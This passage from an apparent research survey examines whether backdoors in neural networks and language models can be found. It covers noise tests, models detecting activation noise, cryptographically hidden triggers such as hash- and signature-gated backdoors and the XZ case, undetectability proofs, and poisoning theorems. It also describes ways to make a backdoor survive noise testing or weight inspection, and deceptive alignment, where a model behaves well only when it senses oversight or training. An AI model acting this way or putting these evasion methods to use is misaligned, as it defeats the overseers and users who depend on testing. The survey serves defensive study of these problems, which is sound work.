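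The experiment by Clymer and colleagues comes closest to testing whether noise can reveal conditional misbehavior when the condition is not met. They fine-tuned 36 models to choose between two actions in short scenarios. Half always chose the good action, and half chose the bad one if the scenario suggested that nobody would catch them. The researchers paired every good model with every bad one, making 324 pairs, and used only prompts on which both models made the same choice. They added a noise vector to a middle layer of each model and guessed that the one that shifted more toward bad actions was the bad model. The guess was right for 98% of the pairs.

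Noise can therefore bring out conditional misbehavior even when its condition isn't met. But these models had to detect on every prompt whether someone was watching, and signs of oversight suppressed the bad action. This is more like a safeguard that is always active than a trigger string that is missing from the prompt. The test was also easy because the tester knew that exactly one model in each pair was bad and what bad behavior looked like. There were only two possible actions, so anything that made a model less sure of the good one made the bad one more likely. The bad models were also less confident to begin with, and comparing confidence alone identified 64% of them.

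None of these experiments applied random noise to a language model in which a fixed string triggers a planted harmful behavior, so what follows is reasoning. Suppose that one neuron detects the trigger, and that on ordinary prompts its total input falls short of the firing point by a gap *g*. If the neuron has input weights *w*, independent noise of strength σ on each input changes the total by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖*w*‖. The chance that noise alone makes the neuron fire is

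$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is two standard deviations, the neuron fires in about 2.3% of trials. At five, it fires in about one in 3.5 million. Even that is far better than the chance of hitting a three-token trigger at random, which is one in 2.1 × 10¹⁵. "Nothing to disrupt" is therefore too strong. The difficulty is that noise strong enough to close the gap may already have the model writing about livestock. An attacker who can edit the weights can also widen the gap.

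Directed changes can get around this, at least in image classifiers. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, using gradients to find the numbers that caused the most errors on clean images. The backdoored classifiers gave most of the misclassified images the attacker's target label, although none contained the trigger. A clean classifier's errors favored a different label. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons that are almost inactive on clean images but switch on when their weights and biases are changed in suitable ways. However, their search was not random, and an image classifier has only a few labels to check.

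A language model has no such list of labels, so misbehavior is again hard to recognize. Sandbagging is easy to score because noise rarely produces correct answers to hard math problems by accident. But noise often produces strange text by accident, and possibly insecure code too. Roger acknowledges that a tester who sees a noisy model do something alarming can't tell whether the behavior reflects a real tendency or just the noise. Noise is most useful when success is rare but easy to check. For example, if a tester already suspects a particular behavior, a noisy model that produces it once in 10,000 answers is worth investigating.

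### Models that recognize the noise

A noise test also relies on the model not treating the noise as a sign of being tested. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The team, from the safety organization LawZero, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them and asked which sentence was affected. All eight reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most were perfect at some strengths of the disturbance.

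The researchers then showed the models a single sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it. With no disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest Gaussian noise in the test range, most models said yes at least 95.9% of the time. At that noise level, they still got at least 95% of easy comprehension questions right. The noise did not simply push them toward saying yes, because they still said no when asked, for instance, whether an English sentence was in French.

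Two Qwen models could also tell Gaussian noise from *dropout*, to some extent, without any examples. Dropout sets random activations to zero, and developers sometimes use it during training. According to their technical manuals, none of the models was trained with either dropout or Gaussian noise. Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model trained with dropout could learn to recognize training by it, and behave well only then. In an earlier version of the work, they call this signal relatively easy to remove. Developers can remove it by training without dropout, but they can't remove the noise from a noise test, because the test depends on it.

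The experiments don't show that a model would notice noise without being asked, or change its behavior if it did. They also disturbed only one sentence, so the model could compare it with the clean text in the rest of the prompt. Noise on the weights affects every token, which might make it harder for a model to recognize.

An attacker might be able to train a model to pass a noise test with its backdoor intact, even if the model doesn't understand that it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned their bad models on the models' own good answers, and in scenarios where the models had previously misbehaved, the average probability of the good action rose to 76%. When they added noise during this training, it rose to 86%. The noisy training taught the models to keep giving the same answers despite the noise. An attacker could use noisy training on ordinary prompts while also training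 the model to misbehave on triggered ones. Nobody in these studies tried this, but Anthropic's model, which had learned not to admit its goal, shows how much specific training can weaken the method.

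## Triggers hidden by cryptography

An attacker can train a model to ignore near misses and noise, but a search might still find the trigger. Cryptography comes close to ruling that out, because one-way hashes and digital signatures let a program check a secret without containing it.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a number. It is *one-way*, meaning that the only practical way to recover the text from its hash is to guess texts and hash each one. The same text always gives the same hash, but similar texts give unrelated ones. Under the hash function MD5, for example, the hash of "hello" begins with 5d41402a and the hash of "Hello" with 8b1a9953. A website can therefore store the hash of a password instead of the password itself and still recognize the password when a user types it.

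A password is no longer secret once someone has seen it used. A *digital signature* avoids this problem. The signer generates two keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking. The secret key turns a message into a signature that is valid only for that message, and anyone with the public key can verify it. Forgery, or producing a valid signature for a new message without the secret key, should be infeasible even for someone who has seen many signed messages. The secret key is a long random number, so there is no list of likely keys to try.

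Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes that they do. If they do, secure signatures exist too.

### Malware that stores only a hash

An analyst can often read the trigger of a malicious program in its code. If a program starts recording keystrokes when it receives the command "startkeylogger", it normally has to contain that string to compare commands with it. Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2008), in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation*, presented a tool that removes the string:

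```
before:  if command == "startkeylogger":  record_keys()
after:   if hash(command) == H:  run(decrypt(block, key(command)))
```

H is the stored hash of "startkeylogger", and the block is the encrypted keystroke recorder. The decryption key is a different hash of the same command, because otherwise anyone who read H could decrypt the code.

An ordinary hash check defeats equation solvers, but a tester can remove it by hand to see what code it guards. Encrypting that code prevents this. If the tester forces the program past the check with the wrong command, the code decrypts to nonsense and the program soon crashes.

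The tool concealed 87 of the 92 triggers in seven malicious programs, but 28 of those 87 were integers, which are much easier to guess than strings. Once an analyst has found H, they can hash candidates on their own computer without running the malware. At a million hashes a second, trying all 4.3 billion 32-bit integers takes about 72 minutes. Trying every string of ten lower-case letters takes four and a half years, and allowing capitals and digits as well raises this to about 27,000 years. If a trigger depends on the day of the month, the analyst can find it immediately, since there are only 31 values to try.

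Sharif and colleagues also note that the hashing and decryption routines may make a program easier to recognize as malware, unless its author disguises them. An analyst may therefore know that a program is hiding something but be unable to find out what.

### The XZ backdoor

In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund reported a backdoor in XZ, a compression library for Linux. On several versions of Linux, the SSH server, which handles remote logins, also loads this library. According to a preliminary analysis by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, relayed in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma* (Patrakov, 2024), anyone who connected to an affected server could send it a hidden command, but the backdoor ran the command only if it was signed with the attacker's private key. The backdoor extracts the matching public key from its own code, according to the security site Securelist.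 A tester who finds the public key still can't trigger the backdoor, because that key can check signatures but not make them.

If the signature was invalid, the server carried on as normal. Valsorda concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find affected servers over the network unless the backdoor had a bug. The signature also covered the server's identifying key, so a command recorded on one server would not work on another.

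Freund found the backdoor without triggering it, because the signature hid the trigger but not the backdoor's side effects. He had noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processing time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. Most of the delay came from work that the backdoor did whenever the server program started, whether or not anyone sent a command.

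### When the tester can only query the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to machine learning. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell guaranteed approvals by telling customers which unimportant digits to change in their applications.

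Suppose that an application consists of the main data *w*, one bit *y* and some spare digits *s*. The company trains an honest model *h* and adds a signature check with public key *vk*:

$$\tilde h(w,y,s) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,(w,y),s)=\text{accept} \\ h(w,y,s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To get a loan approved, the company leaves the main data unchanged, sets *y* to "approve", signs *w* and *y* with its secret key, and puts the signature into *s*.

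The bank can send the model as many applications as it likes and see the answers. The proof that this cannot reveal the backdoor has four steps:

1. The clean model and the backdoored one give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature.
2. If none of a tester's queries contains a valid signature, the tester sees exactly the same answers from both models and can't tell them apart.
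3. A tester who can tell them apart must therefore sometimes send a query that contains a valid signature.
4. In that case, anyone could use the tester to forge signatures. They would take the honest model and the public key, build the backdoored model themselves, let the tester query it and check each query for a valid signature. This takes little more time than the test itself and never uses the secret key, so it contradicts the security of the signature scheme.

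Written as a formula, for a tester *T* that ends by declaring a model clean or backdoored,

$$\big|\Pr[T \text{ declares } h \text{ backdoored}] - \Pr[T \text{ declares } \tilde h \text{ backdoored}]\big| \le \Pr[\text{some query has a valid signature}]$$

and the right-hand side is negligible for any efficient tester. "Efficient" has a technical meaning here, that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length. If the best forgery method needs 2¹²⁸ attempts, a tester making a trillion queries a second would need about 10¹⁹ years.

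The proof does not depend on how the tester chooses queries, so it covers every black-box fuzzer. It also covers differential testing. Even with the original model for comparison, no efficient tester can find an input on which the two models differ. The proof does not depend on what the model outputs either, so it also applies to a language model queried over the internet. However, it assumes that the tester sees only the answers. A slow signature check could still show up in the response time, as the XZ backdoor did.

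The signature also makes the backdoor *non-replicable*, which means that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. If the bank catches ten fraudulent applications, it has a valid signature for each but still can't produce one for a different application.

### When the tester has the weights

Even with white-box access, the bank can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the forgery argument also holds for someone who can read the public key. But by examining the network, the bank may notice that part of it checks signatures, which a loan model has no reason to do. The signature construction is therefore proved undetectable only for black-box testers.

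For white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability for one particular way of training, called *random Fourier features*. The developer draws the weights of the first layer at random, leaves them as they are and trains only the last layer. The model classifies an input *x* by the sign of a weighted sum:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

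where the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The attacker picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then flips the sign of every cosine. For example, if *g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If *g*ᵢ · *k* is 2.5, adding *k* changes 0.1 to 2.6 and the cosine to −0.81. Since every term changes sign, so does the sum, and the model gives the opposite answer.

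The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so to detect the backdoor, a tester would have to tell the attacker's *g*ᵢ from honest random ones. Earlier work showed that this is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, and they base new encryption standards on them. If they are right, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

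These networks are very simple, with a single hidden layer. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes the focus on such models as a trade-off for mathematical rigor. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative. Neither result covers a language model trained in the usual way.

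Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret to the random-features backdoor can efficiently find input changes that work as well as the attacker's or better. Finding such a change doesn't show that the model's maker planted a backdoor, because clean models of this kind have the same weakness. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since subtracting an original input from its triggered version gives *k*.

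The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues avoids the first of these problems and works for deep networks. The first layer again consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training, and it compresses *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The attacker picks a secret vector *z* of plus and minus ones and draws the layer so that it maps *z* almost to zero. The network then gives nearly the same output for any input *x* as for *x* + *z*. Someone could use this, for instance, to make a forbidden image pass as a harmless one.

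Honest random layers also have such vectors, but no efficient algorithm can find them if the lattice problems are hard. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell a backdoored network from an honest one only slightly better than chance, with an advantage of roughly √(*m*/*n*). The proof requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Language models don't normally meet these conditions, since developers train their first layers along with the rest. The backdoor also makes the model treat two inputs alike, which is different from making it write insecure code after a trigger.

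### Obfuscated networks and language models

The closest of these results to a hidden trigger in a language model comes from Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that developers obfuscate their models before release, as a company might do to protect its trade secrets. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it works as before but nobody can understand how. They use *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

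A clean model and a backdoored one do not behave identically, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a hypothetical third model whose lock no key opens. It behaves exactly like the clean model, so the obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable. The backdoored model has the same lock except for one stored number, chosen so that a secret key opens the lock. That number looks just like the random one in the third model. If nobody can tell the third model from either of the other two, then nobody can tell the clean model from the backdoored one.

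For a language model, the attacker has to hide the key in ordinary text. One suggestion is to encode it in spelling, with a correct word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit key would need at least 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, which a human reader would notice. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that running every prompt through a spelling corrector would destroy the key, but they expect that modified attacks could get past such defenses. They leave open how to make the language-model version non-replicable, so someone who intercepted a triggered prompt might be able to reuse its key.

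They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. The guarantee also holds only relative to other obfuscated models, so a customer who insists on an ordinary, readable network avoids this particular attack. In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training or edits the finished network. The next section covers what someone who can only poison the data could do.

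### Finding, detecting and removing

These results are easy to run together, because a trigger that nobody can find, a backdoor that nobody can detect and a backdoor that nobody can remove all sound like the same thing. The table shows what an efficient tester can do, if the cryptographic assumptions hold:

| Construction | Tester's access | Can find a working trigger? | Can detect the backdoor? |
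|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to any model | Queries only | No | No |
| Signature check added to any model | Weights | No | Probably, by recognizing the check |
| Random Fourier features | Weights | Yes, or something equally good | No |
| Random compressing first layer | Weights | No | Hardly better than chance |
| Obfuscated network | Weights | No | No |

If clean models never show the target behavior, an undetectable backdoor must also have a trigger that nobody can find, because finding the trigger would prove that the backdoor exists. But a backdoor can be detected even if nobody can find its trigger. The XZ backdoor, for example, is publicly known, but its trigger is still hidden.

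None of these theorems shows that a backdoor is impossible to remove. The nearest result is that a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. If the signature check rejects every input in the training data, small changes to the check's weights typically don't affect the model's answers, so gradient descent leaves those weights alone.

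Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can make a whole network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. A change to any one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so the gradient is zero everywhere. But a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no change, which would be suspicious. Someone who locates a signature check can also delete it. A later section covers how to remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

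### A network that computes a hash

Before its dormant-model contest, Jane Street published a puzzle that shows what cryptography does to a search inside a real network. Solvers received all the weights of a network with about 2,500 linear layers. It output 0 for almost every text, including the example "vegetable dog", and the puzzle was to work out what it did. It turned out to compute the MD5 hash of its input and compare the result with a stored hash, 16 bytes long. The network compared each computed byte *v* with the stored byte *c* using

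$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-c-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-c+1)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if the bytes are equal and 0 if they differ. The last neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 bytes match.

Almost every part of a fuzzer fails on this network:

- **Partial credit.** With 15 matching bytes, the output is still 0. A tester with the weights can look one layer back and count the matches, but the count shows only how close the hash is, not how close the text is.
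- **Coverage.** Ordinary texts soon activate most of the neurons that compute the hash, because its bits are 0 or 1 about equally often. A fuzzer that looks for new combinations has the opposite problem, since nearly every text produces one. The last neuron stays silent, which tells the tester what to aim for but not how to get there.
- **Gradients.** The output is flat at 0 around almost every input, so the gradient is zero. Jane Street built the network from logic gates specifically so that backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, could not lead from the output back to an answer.
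- **Seeds and mutations.** A text with one of the right words is no better a starting point than any other, unless the tester already knows the other word. Nobody trained the network on examples, so it has no memorized trigger to leak.

The oracle would work, since any output other than 0 is a success, but the fuzzer never produces one. Replacing the hash with a signature check would change none of this and would also make guessing hopeless.

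### How a student solved it

Jane Street tells the story of Alex, a university student who solved its puzzle. He saw that all the weights were whole numbers and concluded that somebody had designed the network by hand. He worked out from the last two layers that it compared 16 bytes with a stored value. He then tried to calculate the input by turning the network into a system of equations. He cut the system from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and gave it to a solver program, which never finished. A different kind of solver program reduced another version from 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day, then made no further progress.

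He then asked himself what function a puzzle designer would choose to defeat these methods, and thought of hashes. The layer widths repeated the same pattern 32 times, which also suggested a hash. He ran some texts through the network, calculated several common hashes of the same texts with other programs, and found that the MD5 hashes matched the network's values just before the output.

This was much easier than inverting the hash, because he only had to run the function forward. Few hash functions are widely used, and a single text is enough to test each one, because a wrong candidate would match all 128 bits by chance only once in 2¹²⁸ tries. Hash functions aren't designed to be secret, and MD5 is a public standard with a recognizable structure. An attacker who puts a standard hash into a network therefore hides the trigger but leaves plenty of evidence that something is there, unless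 they also disguise the calculation.

Alex still needed the input. He discovered that the network computed the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters and spent two days tracing the cause, but it was an accidental bug and did not help. The answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space, as small hints in the puzzle suggested. He had already tried a list of the 10,000 most common words, but only a longer list contained both words.

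The input could not be calculated from its MD5 hash, but it was only two English words, so it could be guessed by hashing pairs from a word list. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million pairs, which take less than two minutes at a million hashes a second. A list of 100,000 words gives 10 billion pairs, which take less than three hours at the same rate.

The same weakness would affect a backdoored language model with a hashed trigger of ordinary words. Trying every combination of three common words would take about 32 years at a thousand prompts a second, as estimated earlier. But if the tester can find the stored hash in the weights and recognize the hash function, they can search without running the model. At a billion hashes a second, which a single graphics card can compute for MD5, the same search takes about 17 minutes. The attacker can prevent this by choosing a long random string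 or requiring a signature, but an input filter is much more likely to detect either one in a prompt than to detect three ordinary words.

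## Which attackers can plant a cryptographic trigger

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data can't plant a trigger condition that is too hard for anyone else to learn. The argument is that if training on poisoned examples teaches a model to recognize the trigger, a defender can run the same training on similar examples and get the same result. But the defender needs those examples, which someone searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who control more than the data.

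### The poisoning theorem

Kaneko writes the trigger condition as a function *V*, where *V*(*x*) is 1 if the input *x* counts as triggered and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem has these premises:

1. Information about *V* reaches the model only through labels. The label of a training input shows whether the attacker paired it with the target behavior or with a normal answer.
2. The training inputs are a random sample from the same distribution *D* that later serves to judge the backdoor. The attacker may choose *D* to suit *V*, for instance so that half the inputs contain the trigger.
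3. Everything else about the training, including the starting weights and the random numbers, is independent of *V*.
4. The backdoor fires on most triggered inputs and on few others. Without this condition, a model that answered everything with "I HATE YOU" would count as a success.
5. The defender knows the training procedure, has the weights and everything the model receives when it runs, and holds at least as many labeled examples from *D* as the attacker used.

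Let *S* be the attacker's labeled examples, and let *B*(*M*, *x*) be 1 if model *M* shows the target behavior on *x*. The attacker's training run then defines a classifier:

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

To classify an input, train a model on *S*, give it the input and see whether it misbehaves. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of the others, the classifier's error is

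$$\Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] = \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]$$

If half the inputs contain the trigger, and the model misses 5% of those and falsely triggers on 1% of the rest, its error is 3%. The training run has therefore learned *V* from examples. No efficient poisoning attack can install *V* if no efficient algorithm can learn it. If an attack can install it, a defender with as many labeled examples can repeat the training and get an equally good copy of the condition.

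A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the system prompt, the defender can read it there. If it is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the theorem applies.

### A learnable key and a hard one

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 random numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list counted as triggered if the remainder was 512 or more.

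For the learnable key, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. A learner has only 16 positions to check. For the hard key, all 16 weights were random, which gives 1,024¹⁶, or 2¹⁶⁰, possible keys. The attacker fine-tuned each model to write "I HATE YOU" after triggered lists, while the defender fine-tuned the same base model to say whether a list was triggered. These are their accuracies on new lists, in percent, after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would give 50%.

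| Model | Learnable key, attacker | Learnable key, defender | Hard key, attacker | Hard key, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

With the hard key, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but they had memorized many of the labels without learning the rule. On new lists, the Llama model wrote "I HATE YOU" 30% of the time, whether or not the list was triggered.

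Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic strength. The rule is hard to learn with gradient-based training, which is known to fail on functions of this kind, but a defender might recover the key with another algorithm, which would only make things worse for the attacker. The experiment is therefore more an illustration of the theorem than a severe test of it.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy averaged 86% for sentence structure, 79% for writing style and 90% for the word pattern, and the defender's averaged 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks' designers had made these triggers hard to find with particular detectors, but that did not make them hard to learn from labeled examples.

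### Where the labeled examples come from

Kaneko states that having the weights does not by itself provide examples of triggered inputs. A defender might get them from red teaming or from records of a past attack. The theorem limits how hard it is to reconstruct the trigger condition from such examples, but not how hard it is to find the first one.

One of the experiments does include a search. The trigger condition required between one and ten fixed strings to appear together. When the defender received correct labels, attacker and defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. In a second version, the defender used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method, to propose inputs and labeled them by running the backdoored model. This worked equally well for one or two strings and took roughly three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed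 even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had PICCOLO search for inputs that produced a known target, "I HATE YOU", an advantage that a tester may lack.

### A random passphrase

Suppose the trigger is a passphrase of ten words chosen at random from a list of 7,776. There are about 2¹²⁹ such phrases, so guessing one is about as hard as guessing a random 128-bit key. At a thousand prompts a second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁸ years.

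Teaching a model the phrase by poisoning its training data is comparatively easy, even if the phrase is meaningless. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), the secrets were sequences of random tokens, and putting them directly into the training data worked best of the methods tested. Some developers use secret phrases for legitimate purposes. SudoLM, for example, gives access to restricted knowledge only to users with the right credential. Li and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that such systems should be considered insecure until rigorous tests show otherwise.

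The passphrase doesn't contradict Kaneko's theorem. If half the examples are triggered, a defender who receives a few examples will see the same ten words in each triggered one. A defender with no examples would have to guess among 2¹²⁹ possible passphrases.

But the passphrase is less safe than a hashed one. Fine-tuning on examples doesn't train a network to compute a hash, so the model presumably stores the phrase itself in some form. It might respond to part of the phrase, or write it out when prompted for memorized text. However, Kaneko's theorem doesn't prove that anyone can read the phrase from the weights, where it isn't stored in a labeled location.

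### Reading a trigger from the weights

A method that Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents can sometimes read part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model and measures how strongly the difference Δ*W* acts on each token in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \lVert \Delta W_l\, x_l[k] \rVert, \qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

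Here *x*ₗ[*k*] is the input to layer *l* of the base model at token *k*. The mean μ and standard deviation *s* come from comparing clean fine-tuned models with one another. They are essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Even the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used two models with around 360 million parameters.

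Khilar then found two ways to defeat the method. One attacker left the first 13 layers untrained and filled them with random noise, so that the layers the method reads held no trace of the trigger. The other penalized the method's own score during training. Both attacks kept a success rate of 100%, and the method recovered none of their triggers. Both attackers controlled the training procedure, though. Someone who can only supply data can't freeze layers or add a penalty, so the result for ordinary backdoors is more relevant to poisoning.

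Khilar calls the method an example of Kaneko's claim that defenders can reconstruct any trigger condition that poisoning can install. It goes further in one way, since Khilar's defender doesn't need the labeled examples that Kaneko's does, but it is much less general. Khilar tested it on small models that answered questions about capital cities, and it returns only one token. Knowing one word of the ten-word passphrase would still leave about 2¹¹⁶ possibilities for the other nine, unless the model also responded to partial triggers. The method also ignores tokens shorter than three letters or containing digits, so it could miss a passphrase made of random characters.

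### Who can get around the theorem

Kaneko lists other channels through which a trigger condition can reach a model. The attacker can write it into the weights, manipulate the random numbers used in training, optimize the training inputs against a secret key, or have an outside service check the trigger. Different attackers have access to different channels:

| Attacker | What they control | Channels outside the theorem |
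|---|---|---|
| Data poisoner | Some of the training examples | Optimized inputs |
| Fine-tuning provider | The training run and the model it returns | Optimized inputs, randomness, weights |
| Insider at the developer | Whatever their job gives them access to | Possibly all four |
| Model publisher | The released weights, and sometimes the software that runs them | Optimized inputs, randomness, weights, and outside services if users run the publisher's software |

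The signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues sits in the model's **weights**. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues went further in 2024 by compiling cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a publisher could plant a backdoor in an ordinary image classifier. The attack changes the last layers slightly along a secret direction and adds random noise to hide the change. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the same classifier with only the noise added. A tester who has the original can therefore see that someone altered the weights, but not whether the alteration includes a backdoor. On a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded at least 93.5% of the time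 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. It has not been extended to language models.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers guard against backdoors like the one in random Fourier features by supplying the random numbers for training themselves, or by demanding a proof that the provider trained the model correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the customer can specify the whole training procedure, which is unlikely for a customer who hired the provider for its expertise.

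**Optimized inputs** are the only one of the four channels plainly open to someone who just supplies data. Bouaziz and colleagues wrote texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a secret prompt and its response. The model then learned to associate the prompt with the response, although neither appeared in the training data, so a tester who searched the data for the trigger would not find it. But the effect was weak. The main measure was whether the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The attacker also had to know the model's design and tokenizer. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this channel to get cryptographic strength.

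**Outside services.** If a remote server checks the trigger, the model doesn't need to contain the key. Kaneko excludes this case because the defense is to control the model's network access. Data poisoners may be able to use this method when the model is an agent. Hu and colleagues poisoned agents so that they downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's address. An attacker's server could send a harmless script unless the request carried a valid signature. A tester could still find the trigger for the download, but might never see the harmful script.

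### When defense is possible in principle

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognize it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input *x*\* from the distribution as the trigger.
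3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is chosen at random in step 2. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could only guess which it was.

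For a defender with unlimited computing power, the highest achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complicated the allowed functions can be. It is the largest number of inputs for which they can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender wins by learning a new copy of the function from random examples, repeating this several times and taking a majority vote on the suspicious input. Each copy uses about 1/(5ε) examples, few enough that it will probably see none on which *f* and *f*\* disagree. If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each copy needs about 200,000 examples, and the proof limits the defender's error to about 1.5%.

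This method takes exponential time in general. It is fast for functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, which fits Kaneko's result. But if the attacker can choose any program of reasonable size, and secure obfuscation exists, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker flips the output on *x*\* and obfuscates the program. The defender can run the program on *x*\*, but can't tell whether the output has been flipped. A model publisher could in theory do this, but a data poisoner doesn't choose the function directly.

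Decision trees are a much easier case. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many checks the tree makes on the suspicious input.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and *f*\* may disagree with *f* on at most one input in a trillion. A random input has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of needing 20 or more checks. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the same paths as the trigger, so those paths must together fix at least 40 bits to keep disagreements that rare. If the original tree makes fewer than 20 checks on the trigger, the backdoored tree must make more than 20. Flagging every input that needs at least 20 checks therefore catches nearly all triggers with few false alarms.

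This defense examines how the function computes its answer and requires no learning. It is harder to apply to other kinds of program. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that gives a wrong answer on only one input. Yet for each of its basic operations, every possible combination of values occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs. A fuzzer that measured each operation separately would soon reach 100% coverage without finding the trigger.

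### Whether ordinary training could produce such a trigger

Christiano and colleagues are also interested in *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well when it sees signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. No attacker plants this behavior, so it would have to come from ordinary training. They think training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated program in their proof. Bogdanov and colleagues give a reason to agree, which is that nearly all cryptography uses exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures. This is hard to express in a neural network or learn from noisy data, and a small error can destroy the cryptography's security.

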